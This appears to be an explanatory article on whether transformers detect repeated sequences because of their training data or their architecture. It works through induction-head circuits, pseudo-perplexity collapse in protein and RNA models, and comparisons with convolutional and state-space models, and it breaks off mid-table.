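# Why transformers detect repeats: training data or architecture

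## What is in-context retrieval, and what are the two explanations of it?

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens and estimates which token belongs at a given place. Tokens are words or pieces of words in text, and single amino acids in a protein. Most large language models are transformers, and biologists also train transformers on proteins and RNA. In-context retrieval means predicting a token by looking up the matching place elsewhere in the same input. For example, when an input contains the same passage twice, a transformer can usually predict the second copy by finding the first and copying what came next.

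A small case shows what the lookup achieves. Draw ten letters at random from the twenty that stand for amino acids, and write the result out twice:

K R D W A M Q E T H K R D W A M Q E T H

There are about ten trillion strings of this length, all equally likely to be drawn. Even a reader who knew every protein in nature could guess each letter of the first copy with only a one in twenty chance of being right. When K appears again in the second copy, the reader can look back to the earlier K and see that R follows it, then D follows R, and so on to the end. One letter is enough to find the place because no letter occurs twice in this string. In a longer string, the reader would have to match two or three letters at a time.

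A repeat is a run of tokens that occurs more than once within one input, exactly or with changes. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) found in *Induction Meets Biology* that two protein models correctly filled in a hidden letter of a random repeated segment more than 99% of the time. Completing repeats this way causes a practical problem, because biologists use a model's confidence in a sequence as a sign that the molecule would work. Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025) showed in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* that repetition raises that confidence even for nonsense sequences.

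### Loss, perplexity and pseudo-perplexity

Developers train these models in two main ways. A next-token model predicts each token from the tokens before it. A masked language model fills in hidden tokens from the context on both sides. Both kinds of training adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss. For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 1/20 gives a loss of ln 20, or about 3.00. Text models choose among far more tokens, so a blind guess gives them a higher loss. It is 10.8 in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), which uses the same test of a random string and its copy.

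Perplexity turns the average loss back into a number of options. For a sequence of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens. The formula does not suit a masked model, which has no left-to-right order of prediction. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, proposed a counterpart, pseudo-perplexity, for which one hides each token in turn and shows the model all the others:

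pseudo-perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | all tokens except xₜ) )

For the ten random letters alone, perplexity and pseudo-perplexity are both 20 if the model predicts the correct odds. When the copy is added, a next-token model with perfect lookup has to guess eleven of the twenty letters: the whole first copy and the K that opens the second, because nothing before that K indicates that a copy is about to start. Its average loss is 11 × 3.00 / 20 = 1.65, and its perplexity is about 5.2. A masked model can see the matching letter in the other copy whichever letter is hidden, so every prediction can be certain and the pseudo-perplexity falls to 1, the lowest possible value. Kantroo and colleagues call this fall an uncertainty collapse.

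Pseudo-perplexity is therefore a poor measure of how likely a whole sequence is. The doubled string came from a one-in-ten-trillion draw, but it gets a perfect score because each letter is certain given the rest.

### Attention and position

The part of a transformer that can perform a lookup is attention. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes it as a memory that the network searches by content. For each position i the network computes a request qᵢ, an address kᵢ and some stored content vᵢ, all of them lists of numbers. It compares the request at one position with the addresses at the others, and returns a weighted average of their contents:

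outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in the request vector, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. In a next-token model, the sums run only over the current and earlier positions. If one address matches the request far better than the others, it gets nearly all the weight, and the average is nearly a copy of the content stored there. To continue the string above after the second K, the network needs the content stored at the first R, so the address at R has to record that K came just before it.

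Comparing the contents of tokens gives little information about their order, so most transformers also have a positional encoding, which represents where each token is in the sequence. Some designs add a vector for each position to the token's own vector, while others adjust how strongly two tokens match according to the distance between them.

### In-context learning and memorisation

Retrieval is one part of in-context learning, a term researchers use in more than one way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two uses. For some researchers, it means picking up a task, such as translation, from a few examples in the prompt. For others, it means that prediction improves as the context grows, which Olsson and colleagues measured by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Neither sense requires the answer to appear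 in the input. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) divides the tasks into extractive ones, where the model has to take the answer from the input, and abstractive ones, where it has to produce something new, such as answering Cairo for Egypt after seeing Greece paired with Athens and China with Beijing. Retrieval is a narrower kind of extraction because it involves matching an earlier passage, which picking out the first word of a list does not. Olsson and colleagues also proposed that the circuit behind retrieval drives most in-context learning in large models, but the question of why transformers detect repeats doesn't depend on that proposal being right.

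A model that retrieves takes the answer from its input, whereas a model that has memorised the answer stored it in its parameters during training. For example, a model that finishes a famous verse from its opening line may have memorised the verse. Duplicates, which are whole documents that occur more than once in the training set, are an obvious source of memorised text. One can distinguish retrieval from memorisation by altering a letter in the first copy in the input, which changes a retrieved prediction but not a memorised one.

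Random strings have become the usual test because they remove most of the ambiguity. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains that they avoid interference from the normal statistics of tokens. Olsson and colleagues worried more specifically that, in ordinary text, an attention head (one of the units that carry out attention in parallel) might simply promote earlier words that would plausibly fit next, which would resemble a lookup. Among random tokens, no token fits better than any other. The confusion is harder to avoid with natural sequences, and Kantroo and colleagues warn that researchers could mistake the effects of retrieval for memorisation.

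### The two explanations

Kantroo and colleagues also asked where the ability comes from. The training data may contain enough repeats for models to learn to exploit them, the ability may be "a quirk that stems from the model's architecture", or both may contribute. These explanations can't be tested as stated, because every trained model has an architecture and has seen some data. To test them, we need to specify what each predicts would happen if either the data or the architecture changed while the other stayed the same.

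The training-data explanation is that models detect repeats because repeats were common and predictable in training. Whenever a passage recurs, a model that copies from the earlier match lowers its loss. This reduction in loss is the copying reward, and training strengthens whatever produces it. The data must repeat so many different things that learning a general rule lowers loss more than memorizing particular passages. A general rule also works on random strings, so the training set doesn't need to contain any. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) makes this idea measurable with two quantities, frequency and reliability. Suppose that token B has followed token A somewhere in the input. Frequency is how often A occurs again in the same context, and reliability is how often B follows when it does. If the explanation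 is right, retrieval should depend on both, and a transformer that never received a copying reward should not retrieve.

The architectural explanation is that models detect repeats because of how attention, depth and positional encoding work. If so, a different kind of network trained on the same data should retrieve differently. The explanation may also predict that the same transformer would still retrieve when trained on data without repeats, but that depends on what "architectural" means, and people use the word for at least three claims.

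### Three senses of "architectural"

The weakest claim is that a transformer *can represent* the lookup, meaning that some setting of its parameters performs it. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved this for a task in which the model reads a string and a copy marker, then must reproduce the string. They constructed a two-layer transformer that matches the last n tokens against the input and outputs whatever followed them there. It can fail only if some stretch of about n tokens occurs twice in the string. For L tokens drawn at random from an alphabet of D, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ, which is 1.25% when L = 10, D = 20 and n = 3. The network needs very little capacity, since its width grows only in proportion to n log D. But Jelassi and colleagues say explicitly that the proof does not show that training would ever find these parameters.

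The claim that transformers learn the lookup easily is stronger than the claim that they can express it. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, call these two properties learnability and expressivity, and their experiments show why one should not infer learnability from theory about expressivity. On parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, their transformers failed to fit even the training examples, which they attribute to an obstacle in training rather than a limit on what the network can express. On a task that chains several lookups together, small transformers succeeded, even on longer strings than those in training, although one prominent theory had classed the task as hard. That theory leaves out attention that depends on content, which a lookup needs. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*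 (2026) describes one way in which a solution can exist but training can still struggle to find it. In the simple recognition task it analyses, attention receives no useful training signal until the output layer has become informative. In the experiments suggesting that lookups are easy to learn, every training example rewarded the lookup, so they show how quickly a transformer learns to copy when copying is rewarded, but not what it does without that reward.

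The strongest claim is that a transformer performs the lookup before training, because even random parameters compute it. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) distinguished this possibility from the lookup merely being easy to learn. To test it, they froze a network's inner layers at their random starting values and trained only the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions. If such a network can recall an item from its input, the frozen layers could already perform the lookup, given a suitable code for the tokens. But finding that code still requires training on examples that reward recall, so success would not show that an untrained model retrieves.

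These claims lead to different predictions about a model trained on data without repeats. Even random data, however, contains some repeats by chance. In 1,000 random letters from an alphabet of twenty, each possible pair appears about two and a half times on average. These repeats don't help prediction, because whatever followed A last time follows it again only one time in twenty. The experiment therefore has to remove the benefit of copying. One can choose data in which copying predicts the next token no better than chance, or keep the repeats and not count the tokens that a copy would predict. Şahin and colleagues use the second method.

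| Claim | Retrieval in a model that never earned a copying reward | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data explanation | None, or close to chance | Retrieval at full strength |
| A transformer can represent the lookup | No prediction either way | A proof that no transformer of that size can do it |
| A transformer learns the lookup easily | Little or none, but quick to appear once a few useful repeats enter the data | Transformers needing as much repetition as other networks |
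| A transformer performs the lookup before training | Present from the start, unless training erases it | No trace of it in untrained models |

The first and third rows are compatible. If transformers learn the lookup easily but still need a reward to learn it, then the data explain why a given model retrieves, and the architecture explains why so little repetition was enough. The explanations conflict over retrieval that appears without any reward for copying. Such retrieval could exist before training, or it could be a by-product of learning something else. For example, a model might learn to track which token came before which in order to handle ordinary grammar, and end up with most of the parts of a lookup. Retrieval that arose as a by-product would be architectural in a fairly strong sense, but a test on untrained models would not detect it.

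## What do protein and RNA models do with repeated sequences?

Kantroo and colleagues demonstrated the uncertainty collapse using 1,000 natural protein domains, which are parts of proteins that fold as units, and randomly generated sequences of matching length. They measured the pseudo-perplexity of each sequence alone and again with a copy attached. Their models included the 8-million- and 650-million-parameter versions of ESM2, a family of masked transformers for proteins.

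Doubling a sequence lowered its pseudo-perplexity to about 1 in both versions of ESM2, for domains and random sequences alike. The effect does not need a large network, since the smaller version has 6 layers and the larger has 33, according to the review *Transformers meets neoantigen detection*. That fits the proof by Jelassi and colleagues that two layers are enough in principle, although their construction was for a next-token model.

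Besides distorting these scores, repetition is a nuisance when biologists use such models to design new proteins. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2026) reduces repetition by adjusting a model's internal activity while it generates a sequence.

Kantroo and colleagues also tested ProGen2, a next-token protein model, and its uncertainty fell less. Much of that difference comes from the score. *Separating selection from mutation in antibody language models* gives the usual convention for ProGen2, which is ordinary perplexity, and that still counts the guesses in the first copy. If a sequence of N residues (the amino acids in a chain) has perplexity P on its own, its total loss is N ln P. A perfectly copied second half adds almost nothing to the loss but doubles the number of tokens:

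perplexity of the doubled sequence ≈ exp( N ln P / 2N ) = √P

For a long random protein, P is about 20, so even perfect lookup leaves a perplexity of about 4.5. The smaller fall therefore doesn't show that ProGen2 is worse at retrieval. A fair comparison of the two kinds of model would require scoring ProGen2 on the second copy alone.

### Evidence for a lookup

A model can predict a repeated random sequence better than chance only by using the other copy. With a natural domain, seeing it twice might instead give the model more evidence about the type of protein, which could make it more confident at every position without any copying.

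Kantroo and colleagues tested this by interfering with the matching residue. When they hid it as well, the model became uncertain again, even though almost all of the other copy was still visible. When they changed it to the amino acid lysine, the prediction for the hidden residue changed. The prediction would hardly depend on that one residue if it came from a general impression of the protein, and not at all if the answer were stored in the parameters. Both results are what we would expect if the network finds the matching position and reads the residue there.

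Pomerants and colleagues provide a partial replication in two newer transformers, ESM-3 and ESM-C, which were more than 99% accurate on random repeats. Each random sequence was 200 residues long and contained two copies of a segment of 10 to 30 residues. The models therefore had to find a short match among mostly unrelated residues, which is harder than noticing that a whole input is doubled. On natural proteins with two identical segments, accuracy was 99.0% for ESM-3 and 99.4% for ESM-C. ESM-3 was also trained on protein structures and descriptions of function, whereas ESM-C was trained only on sequences, so the ability does not depend on that extra material. Pomerants and colleagues studied only protein transformers, so they did not replicate the comparison of architectures or the RNA test described below.

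### How exact does the copy have to be?

ESM2 can still retrieve a hidden residue from the other copy when half the positions in one copy have changed. Such a copy is still easy to distinguish statistically from an unrelated sequence. It agrees with its original at about 50 of 100 positions, while two unrelated random stretches of that length agree at about 5. But a network can use that evidence only if it compares many positions at once, or at least does not depend on an exact match right next to the hidden residue.

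Kantroo and colleagues designed a harder test of this using "one-skip" sequences, in which matching positions alternate with mismatched ones, so the two copies never share two residues in a row. The simplest lookup rule, finding an earlier occurrence of the neighbouring token and copying the token beside it, fails here because the neighbours of a matching position never match. ESM2 still succeeded at retrieval, so it must be able to use residues further away, perhaps through the attention heads that Pomerants and colleagues found, which attend a fixed number of places to the left or right.

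ESM2 could also use a match of only ten residues, even with hundreds of residues between the two occurrences. Ten residues are almost certain to identify a single position. A random sequence of 1,000 residues has about 500,000 pairs of starting points, and each pair has a one in ten trillion chance of matching over ten residues, so the chance of any accidental match is about one in 20 million. Retrieval failed when the copies were around 1,000 residues apart, which could reflect ESM2's positional encoding or the lengths of its training sequences.

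Kantroo and colleagues also found that when a hidden residue near either end of a sequence had possible sources on both sides, the prediction tended to follow the source on the side away from that end. This preference would not appear if the network treated all equally good matches alike, so whether the network uses a match depends on where the match lies as well as how well it fits.

Pomerants and colleagues tested how well protein models handle inexact natural repeats. They collected proteins containing two copies of a segment that differed at up to half their positions, then hid a residue that was the same in both copies but next to one that differed. ESM-3 predicted 79.0% of these residues correctly and ESM-C 79.7%. The models may have predicted some of them from general patterns in proteins, since natural sequences are partly predictable without using the other copy. Performance was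 low and unstable when the copies differed by insertions or deletions, which shift the later residues out of alignment.

The training-data explanation predicts that models will tolerate substitutions. Protein repeats often begin as identical segments and then diverge through mutation, so a model that detected only exact copies would miss many chances to lower its loss. But the architecture could also explain this tolerance, because attention scores how well a query matches a key and does not require an exact match. The weakness with insertions and deletions is just as ambiguous. Evolution produces those too, so either training rewards handling them too little, or the network has difficulty following an alignment whose offset changes partway through.

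### Convolutional and state-space models

Kantroo and colleagues then tested repeated sequences on two protein models that are not transformers. The convolutional model CARP collapsed only when the repeated unit was shorter than about 70 residues. LC-PLM, a state-space model, did not collapse even when a unit of 5 to 9 residues occurred 32 times in a row. These results are the study's most direct evidence that architecture matters.

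CARP comes from Yang, Fusi and Lu (2023), in *Convolutions are competitive with transformers for protein sequence pretraining*. A convolutional layer updates each position from a few others at fixed distances, using the same weights everywhere in the sequence. CARP's layers each combine five positions. The spacing between those positions is 1 in the first layer and doubles with each layer up to 128, after which the cycle starts again. A layer with spacing s reaches 2s residues to either side, so one cycle of eight layers reaches

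2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128) = 510 residues.

MultiMolecule's *carp 76m* page lists 16 layers for the smallest released model and 56 for the largest. The smallest therefore has two cycles and a range of 1,020 residues to either side, while the largest has seven cycles and a range of 3,570. A copy 100 residues away is well within range of both, so range alone does not explain CARP's limit of 70.

A more likely cause is that CARP can't search by content. Attention can read from the best match at any distance, whereas each connection in a convolutional network spans a fixed distance. To copy from 40 residues away, the network has to detect that the sequence repeats at that distance and carry the right letter across 40 places, and what it learns for 40 doesn't automatically work for 41. It could plausibly learn this for short distances, where useful repeats may be more frequent, but not for long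 ones.

CARP models proteins reasonably well overall. Yang and colleagues report a test loss of 2.02 for the largest version, against 1.96 for ESM-1b, an earlier transformer of about the same size (perplexities of 7.5 and 7.1), although the two test sets were different. They concluded that pretraining is effective because of the pretraining task rather than the transformer architecture. That may be right for most uses of protein models, but the collapse on repeats is a large difference that barely shows up in the average loss.

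A state-space model works differently again. It reads along the sequence and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers h that it updates at each residue x and uses to compute an output y:

hₖ = A hₖ₋₁ + B xₖ,  yₖ = C hₖ

LC-PLM uses Mamba, in which B and C depend on the current token, so the network can select what to store in the summary, h. It runs one pass in each direction because it is a masked model. Unlike attention, it can't go back to an earlier residue, so anything it needs later has to be kept in h, whose size is fixed.

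Limited memory could easily explain a failure on long copies, but it can't explain one on units of 5 to 9 residues. Nine random amino acids carry about 39 bits of information, and the 740-million-parameter version of LC-PLM has a width of 1,536 numbers, according to *Long-context Protein Language Modeling Using Bidirectional Mamba with Shared Projection Layers* (2024), which introduced the model. The sequence also offers 32 chances to notice the pattern. It seems much more likely that training never led the network to exploit such repeats than that it had no room to store them. The test therefore provides more evidence about learnability than about expressivity.

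The same paper reports that LC-PLM's average loss was 13.5% lower than that of ESM2 models of similar size. A model can evidently predict natural proteins well without the kind of lookup that ESM2 performs. Either copying lowers the loss on ordinary proteins only a little compared with everything else a model can learn, or LC-PLM makes up for the missing lookup in other ways.

### Did the three models see the same data?

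The comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the models also differed in other ways. Their training data were similar, though. All three were trained on UniRef50, a public collection that groups proteins sharing at least 50% of their sequence and keeps one representative of each group. This removes near-duplicate proteins but leaves repeats within a protein intact, so each model should have been trained on many of the same internal repeats.

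| Model | Architecture | Training sequences | Repeats that caused a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | Transformer | UniRef50 | Whole domains and random sequences written twice |
| CARP | Convolutional | UniRef50, March 2020 release | Units shorter than about 70 residues |
| LC-PLM | State-space | UniRef50, January 2024 release, without synthetic proteins | None, even with 5 to 9 residues repeated 32 times |

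CARP and LC-PLM also had similar training tasks. Each model had to predict 15% of the residues. Of those, 80% were hidden, 10% were replaced with random amino acids and 10% were left unchanged.

Other differences are uncontrolled. The training collections date from different years, and LC-PLM's excludes proteins labelled as synthetic constructs. If designed proteins are unusually repetitive, excluding them made copying less useful during training, though natural repeats remained. CARP was trained on sequences of up to 2,048 residues and LC-PLM on blocks of 1,024. The models also differ in depth, optimiser settings and amount of training. The public ESM2 with 650 million parameters was trained on about 1 trillion tokens, while LC-PLM has versions trained on 100 billion and 1 trillion.

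Some of these differences should have produced the opposite result. CARP's longer training inputs gave it more opportunity to learn from distant repeats, yet it retrieved over shorter distances than ESM2. It is hard to see how a change of release date could explain the difference between complete certainty and no collapse at all. The amount of training is harder to dismiss, because a network might learn to copy only after it has learned easier things.

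Better comparisons may already be possible without training new models. Yang and colleagues retrained some of the smaller ESM transformers on CARP's dataset, and the LC-PLM team trained an ESM2 with 650 million parameters on LC-PLM's dataset. Both groups compared ordinary loss and usefulness in biology, but neither tested these models on repeats. Because the models in each pair share a dataset, testing them on a few hundred random sequences, each followed by a copy of itself, would compare the architectures without a difference in training data.

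The comparison supports the claim that transformers learn the lookup more easily than the other two architectures. It does not show that they would learn it without a reward for copying, because all three trained on proteins that contain repeats.

### RNA and the reversed complement

Kantroo and colleagues used RNA to study the role of the training data. RNA is a chain built from four kinds of nucleotide, A, C, G and U. A tends to pair with U and C with G, so a chain can fold back on itself into a hairpin whose two arms stick together. Because the chain reverses direction at the fold, the second arm matches the first in reverse order, with each letter replaced by its partner. Biologists call this the reversed complement. If one arm is GGCAU, the other is AUGCC.

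This test used RiNALMo, a masked transformer that Penić, Vlašić and colleagues (*RiNALMo*, 2024) trained on 36 million sequences of non-coding RNA, which does not carry instructions for making a protein. The model uses rotary positional encoding and treats each nucleotide as one token. Many non-coding RNAs work by folding, so a hidden nucleotide in one arm of a hairpin can often be predicted from its partner in the other.

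Kantroo and colleagues tested the model on sequences in which a segment was followed by one of four segments related to it. In the table, the first segment is GGCAU.

| Relation | Second segment | Order | Letters | Did RiNALMo retrieve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct repeat | GGCAU | Same | Same | Yes |
| Reversed complement | AUGCC | Reversed | Exchanged | Yes, fully in the 650-million-parameter model |
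| Reversed only | UACGG | Reversed | Same | No |
| Complemented only | CCGUA | Same | Exchanged | No |

All four second segments are equally informative, since anyone who knows the rule can work out every letter from the first segment. To see why the pattern of successes and failures points to the training data, write the first segment as x₁ … xₙ and the second as y₁ … yₙ, and let c stand for exchanging a letter with its partner. The four rules are:

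- direct repeat: yᵢ = xᵢ
- reversed complement: yᵢ = c(xₙ₊₁₋ᵢ)
- reversed only: yᵢ = xₙ₊₁₋ᵢ
- complemented only: yᵢ = c(xᵢ)

To predict a hidden letter from a reversed complement, the transformer must align two segments that run in opposite directions, with the source position moving left as the hidden position moves right. It must also replace the letter it finds with that letter's partner. Its success shows that it can do both. Its success on direct repeats shows that it can also align segments that run in the same direction and copy letters unchanged. The two relations it missed, reversal without complement and complement without reversal, require only different combinations of these abilities, which folding gives RNA no particular reason to favour.

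The trained network may not have separate parts for alignment and exchange. It might have learned hairpins as one inseparable skill, in which case its success with hairpins would not show that either half was available for other uses. This possibility matters less for the conclusion about architecture. Before training, the vectors that represent the four nucleotides are arbitrary, and nothing in the architecture marks A and U as partners. The architecture therefore gives no reason why a reversed copy with A and U exchanged and C and G exchanged should be easier to learn than a reversed copy with every letter the same. If anything, the copy with the same letters should be easier. The model nevertheless learned the version with the exchange and not the plainer one, so the difference must come from the data.

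The failure on complemented segments is weaker evidence than the failure on segments that are only reversed, which is hard to attribute to the architecture. An architecture could make it easier to copy a letter than to replace it with its complement, and that alone might explain why models succeed on direct repeats and fail on complemented segments.

Even so, the inference has gaps. Kantroo and colleagues did not retrain RiNALMo on altered data, so they could not show whether adding reversed segments would make it retrieve from them, or whether removing hairpins would stop it from retrieving reversed complements. They also did not measure how often each of the four patterns occurs in the training set. Hairpins are certainly common in RNA, and the other two patterns have no equally well-known cause, so it is plausible that reversed complements occur more often than those two, but without a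 count this remains an assumption.

Even with those gaps filled, the result would only help explain which kind of retrieval a model learns. Models appear to learn retrieval from reversed complements when it helps them predict their training data. Direct copying could still be a by-product of other learning, with training data that favor a particular kind of retrieval needed only for the less natural forms.

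### In-context learning in DNA models

Work on DNA has asked more broadly whether a model trained only on genomes can infer a rule from examples. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, using Evo 2, a family of models that predict the next nucleotide. They describe the findings of Kantroo and colleagues as copying earlier tokens, not as evidence that a model can infer a hidden function.

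Breslow and colleagues chose 100 functions that turn one eight-bit string into another, for example by reversing it, shifting it or flipping every bit. They used two randomly chosen nucleotides to stand for 0 and 1, and gave the model between 1 and 128 worked examples followed by a string to transform. That string was never among the examples, so the model could not look up the answer in an earlier example. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to Qwen3, a family of text models, with digits in place of nucleotides.

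In both the Evo 2 and Qwen3 families, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the Evo 2 models with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters got more than 40% of answers exactly right, and the largest Qwen3 model, with 14 billion, got almost 35%. All three did better than always guessing the most common output among the examples. This sort of learning evidently doesn't require human language.

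Two of the functions are closely related to repeats. The identity function requires the model to copy the string it has just read. The NOT function keeps the order but swaps the two letters, much like the complemented segments that RiNALMo failed to use. The largest Evo 2 model scored 62.5% on each, while the largest Qwen3 scored 12.5% on identity and 0% on NOT. Evo 2's scores are high for functions whose answers depend on all eight bits, on which the same model averaged only about 20%. But each percentage comes from eight trials, so 62.5% means five correct answers.

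The gap between the two families is weak evidence about which is better at copying. Breslow and colleagues point out that Evo 2 trained entirely on long strings of a few symbols, while Qwen3 saw very little text like that, and that Qwen3 learns the identity function easily when the examples have arrows and line breaks. The NOT result is more useful for interpreting the RNA test, because it shows that a model trained on biological sequences can keep the order and exchange the letters, at least sometimes and after 128 demonstrations. The two results do not conflict, since RiNALMo had no demonstrations, is a masked model and is much smaller than the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2.

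Evo 2 also cannot settle the dispute about architecture. It mixes convolutional and attention layers, and Breslow and colleagues take its success to mean that in-context learning does not need a pure transformer. But they had no ordinary transformer trained on DNA at a comparable scale. The attention layers could be finding matches alone or together with the convolutional layers, and accuracy on the bit-string tasks would look the same either way.

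## How does a transformer find the earlier copy?

Suppose that a next-token model has read A B … A, so that B is the natural continuation. Attention can retrieve B only if B's address records that A came before it, but at the start each position holds little more than its own token. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes how two attention heads in different layers get round this:

1. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. B's position now also holds a record that A came before it.
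2. An induction head, in a later layer, compares the second A with these records. It attends to B, whose record contains A, and makes B more likely as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence, regardless of how the head produces it. The head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output makes that token more likely (copying). Researchers usually measure prefix matching with the prefix-matching score, which is the head's average attention to that token on such a sequence.

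### The matrices behind the two heads

Let xᵢ be the vector that the network holds at position i when a head reads it. The head multiplies xᵢ by a matrix W_Q to get the request, which researchers call the query. It uses W_K to get the address, or key, and W_V to get the content. A fourth matrix, W_O, converts the head's result into a vector that the network adds to xᵢ. These matrices matter only through two products:

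- the query-key matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, which gives the match score xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ between positions i and j
- the output-value matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, which turns the attended vector xⱼ into the output W_OV xⱼ

The first determines where the head attends, and the second determines what it writes as a result.

To see how the two heads fit together, write e(t) for the vector that represents token t, and suppose that these vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The previous-token head attends one place back, which the positional encoding makes possible. Call its output-value matrix P. It moves a token's identity into a part of the vector that the tokens' own identities leave free. If Z is the token before the second A, the network then holds

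at B: e(B) + P e(A)

at the second A: e(A) + P e(Z)

The induction head needs a high score wherever the query's own token equals the token recorded in the key. This matrix provides it:

W_QK = c Σₜ e(t) (P e(t))ᵀ

Multiplying out gives a score of c at B and 0 at every position that follows some other token. The score doesn't depend on which token B is, so the same matrix works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. The induction head's output-value matrix then only has to turn e(B) into a vector that raises the probability of B.

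Softmax, the formula that converts scores into attention weights, determines how large the score has to be. In the string K R D W A M Q E T H K, the last K can attend to eleven positions. If R has a score of s (after the division by √d) and the other ten have 0,

weight on R = exp(s) / (exp(s) + 10)

A score of 2 puts 42% of the attention on R, and a score of 5 puts 94% there. With 1,000 positions to choose from, a score of 5 puts 13% on R, and reaching 94% again takes a score of about 9.6. The required score therefore grows with the length of the input, but only logarithmically.

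The calculation assumes a single earlier K. In a random protein of 200 residues, each amino acid occurs about ten times, so a head that matched one letter would spread its attention over about ten places. To find the earlier copy, the head needs to match several letters at once. Two layers are still enough for that, as in the construction by Jelassi and colleagues. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can also estimate from the input what usually follows any sequence of k tokens.

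Heads in trained models do use more than one token to find the earlier copy. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave the text model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times in a row. One induction head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another mostly to the first, and a third spread its attention over all of them. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third repetition, two of the heads barely attended to it, even though it still contained every word they could have matched.

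A transformer can also build the circuit another way. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position instead of its identity. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This works only if the network adds positional information to the token vectors, so the choice of positional encoding can affect which circuit a model learns.

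### Why one layer is not enough

Both versions require two steps in order. The heads in a layer all read the same vectors, so an induction head can't use what a previous-token head in its own layer is writing. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that two steps are needed because B and the second A initially share no information.

One might still hope that a single layer could manage in some less obvious way. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that it can't unless it is very large. Their proof uses inputs such as

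0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 0 ?

The tokens come in pairs, a marker followed by a bit. One marker is a question mark, and so is the final token, so the right answer is the bit after the first question mark (here, 1). In a single layer, each bit's contribution to the final position depends on its value and place, but not on the marker beside it. The bits' combined contribution is therefore the same wherever the first question mark is, so it has to preserve all the bits for the answer to be right in every case.

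In a one-layer transformer, h × m × p must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the input, where h is the number of heads, m is the width of the vectors and p is the number of bits of precision. With two layers, h and m can stay fixed while p grows only with the logarithm of the length. The transformer in the proof attends in both directions, so the limit is not specific to next-token models.

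Trained one-layer models fail well within this limit. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained text models with 16 heads and a width of 512 on inputs of 512 tokens. Even with 16-bit numbers, h × m × p is about 131,000, so the theorem does not rule out success. Yet repetition barely improved the one-layer models' predictions. The two- and three-layer models abruptly learned to retrieve after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps. Either a single layer of that size still can't represent the lookup, for reasons the theorem doesn't capture, or training doesn't find the solution.

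A transformer needs two layers for this only if it uses ordinary attention. Olsson and colleagues removed the need for a second layer by building the one-position shift into the keys.

### What changes when the model sees both sides

A masked model has a further problem, because the token that would supply the query is hidden. Every hidden position starts with the same vector, so that vector can't determine where to look. Catruna and Radoi studied how networks solve this in masked diffusion language models, which write text by filling in hidden tokens over several rounds. They compared these models with next-token models of the same size trained on the same web text.

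The masked models learned a two-sided version of the circuit. In the first layer, one head copies the identity of the token on the left and another copies that of the token on the right. Suppose one copy contains X A Y and the other contains X, a hidden token and Y. The first layer records X and Y both at A and at the hidden position. An induction head in the second layer matches the two records, attends to A and copies it. In a next-token model, the first layer mainly prepares the key, but here it must also prepare the query.

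Catruna and Radoi measured retrieval as the gain in the log probability of the correct token when the sequence contains a copy. In the two-layer masked models, the gain was 4.13 when the copy came earlier, which multiplies the probability by about 60, and 4.07 when it came later. When only the neighbours on the left were visible, the masked models gained 2.23, less than the 3.46 of the next-token models. When both sides were visible, the masked models gained 4.39, so their advantage came from the extra context and not from a better one-sided mechanism.

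Catruna and Radoi tested whether the two sides supply separate evidence by writing prompts in which the left neighbour matched a place containing one answer and the right neighbour matched a place containing another. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Disabling the head that reads the left neighbour shifted the prediction towards the answer supported by the right, and disabling the other head did the reverse.

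Matching one neighbour on each side gave a gain of 2.28, matching two gave 4.29, and further matches added almost nothing. Catruna and Radoi also found weaker heads that read two places away. Such heads could explain how ESM2 handles the one-skip sequences of Kantroo and colleagues, in which the immediate neighbours never match but the next ones do. However, Catruna and Radoi studied small text models without feed-forward blocks, and a protein model could use a much wider window.

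### The circuit in ESM-3 and ESM-C

Pomerants and colleagues looked for the circuit in two full-sized protein transformers. They used the same three hidden-residue tasks they had used to measure accuracy. To find natural repeats, they ran the program RADAR on a sample of 10 million proteins from UniRef50.

| Task | Sequences collected | ESM-3 accuracy | ESM-C accuracy | Circuit size in ESM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
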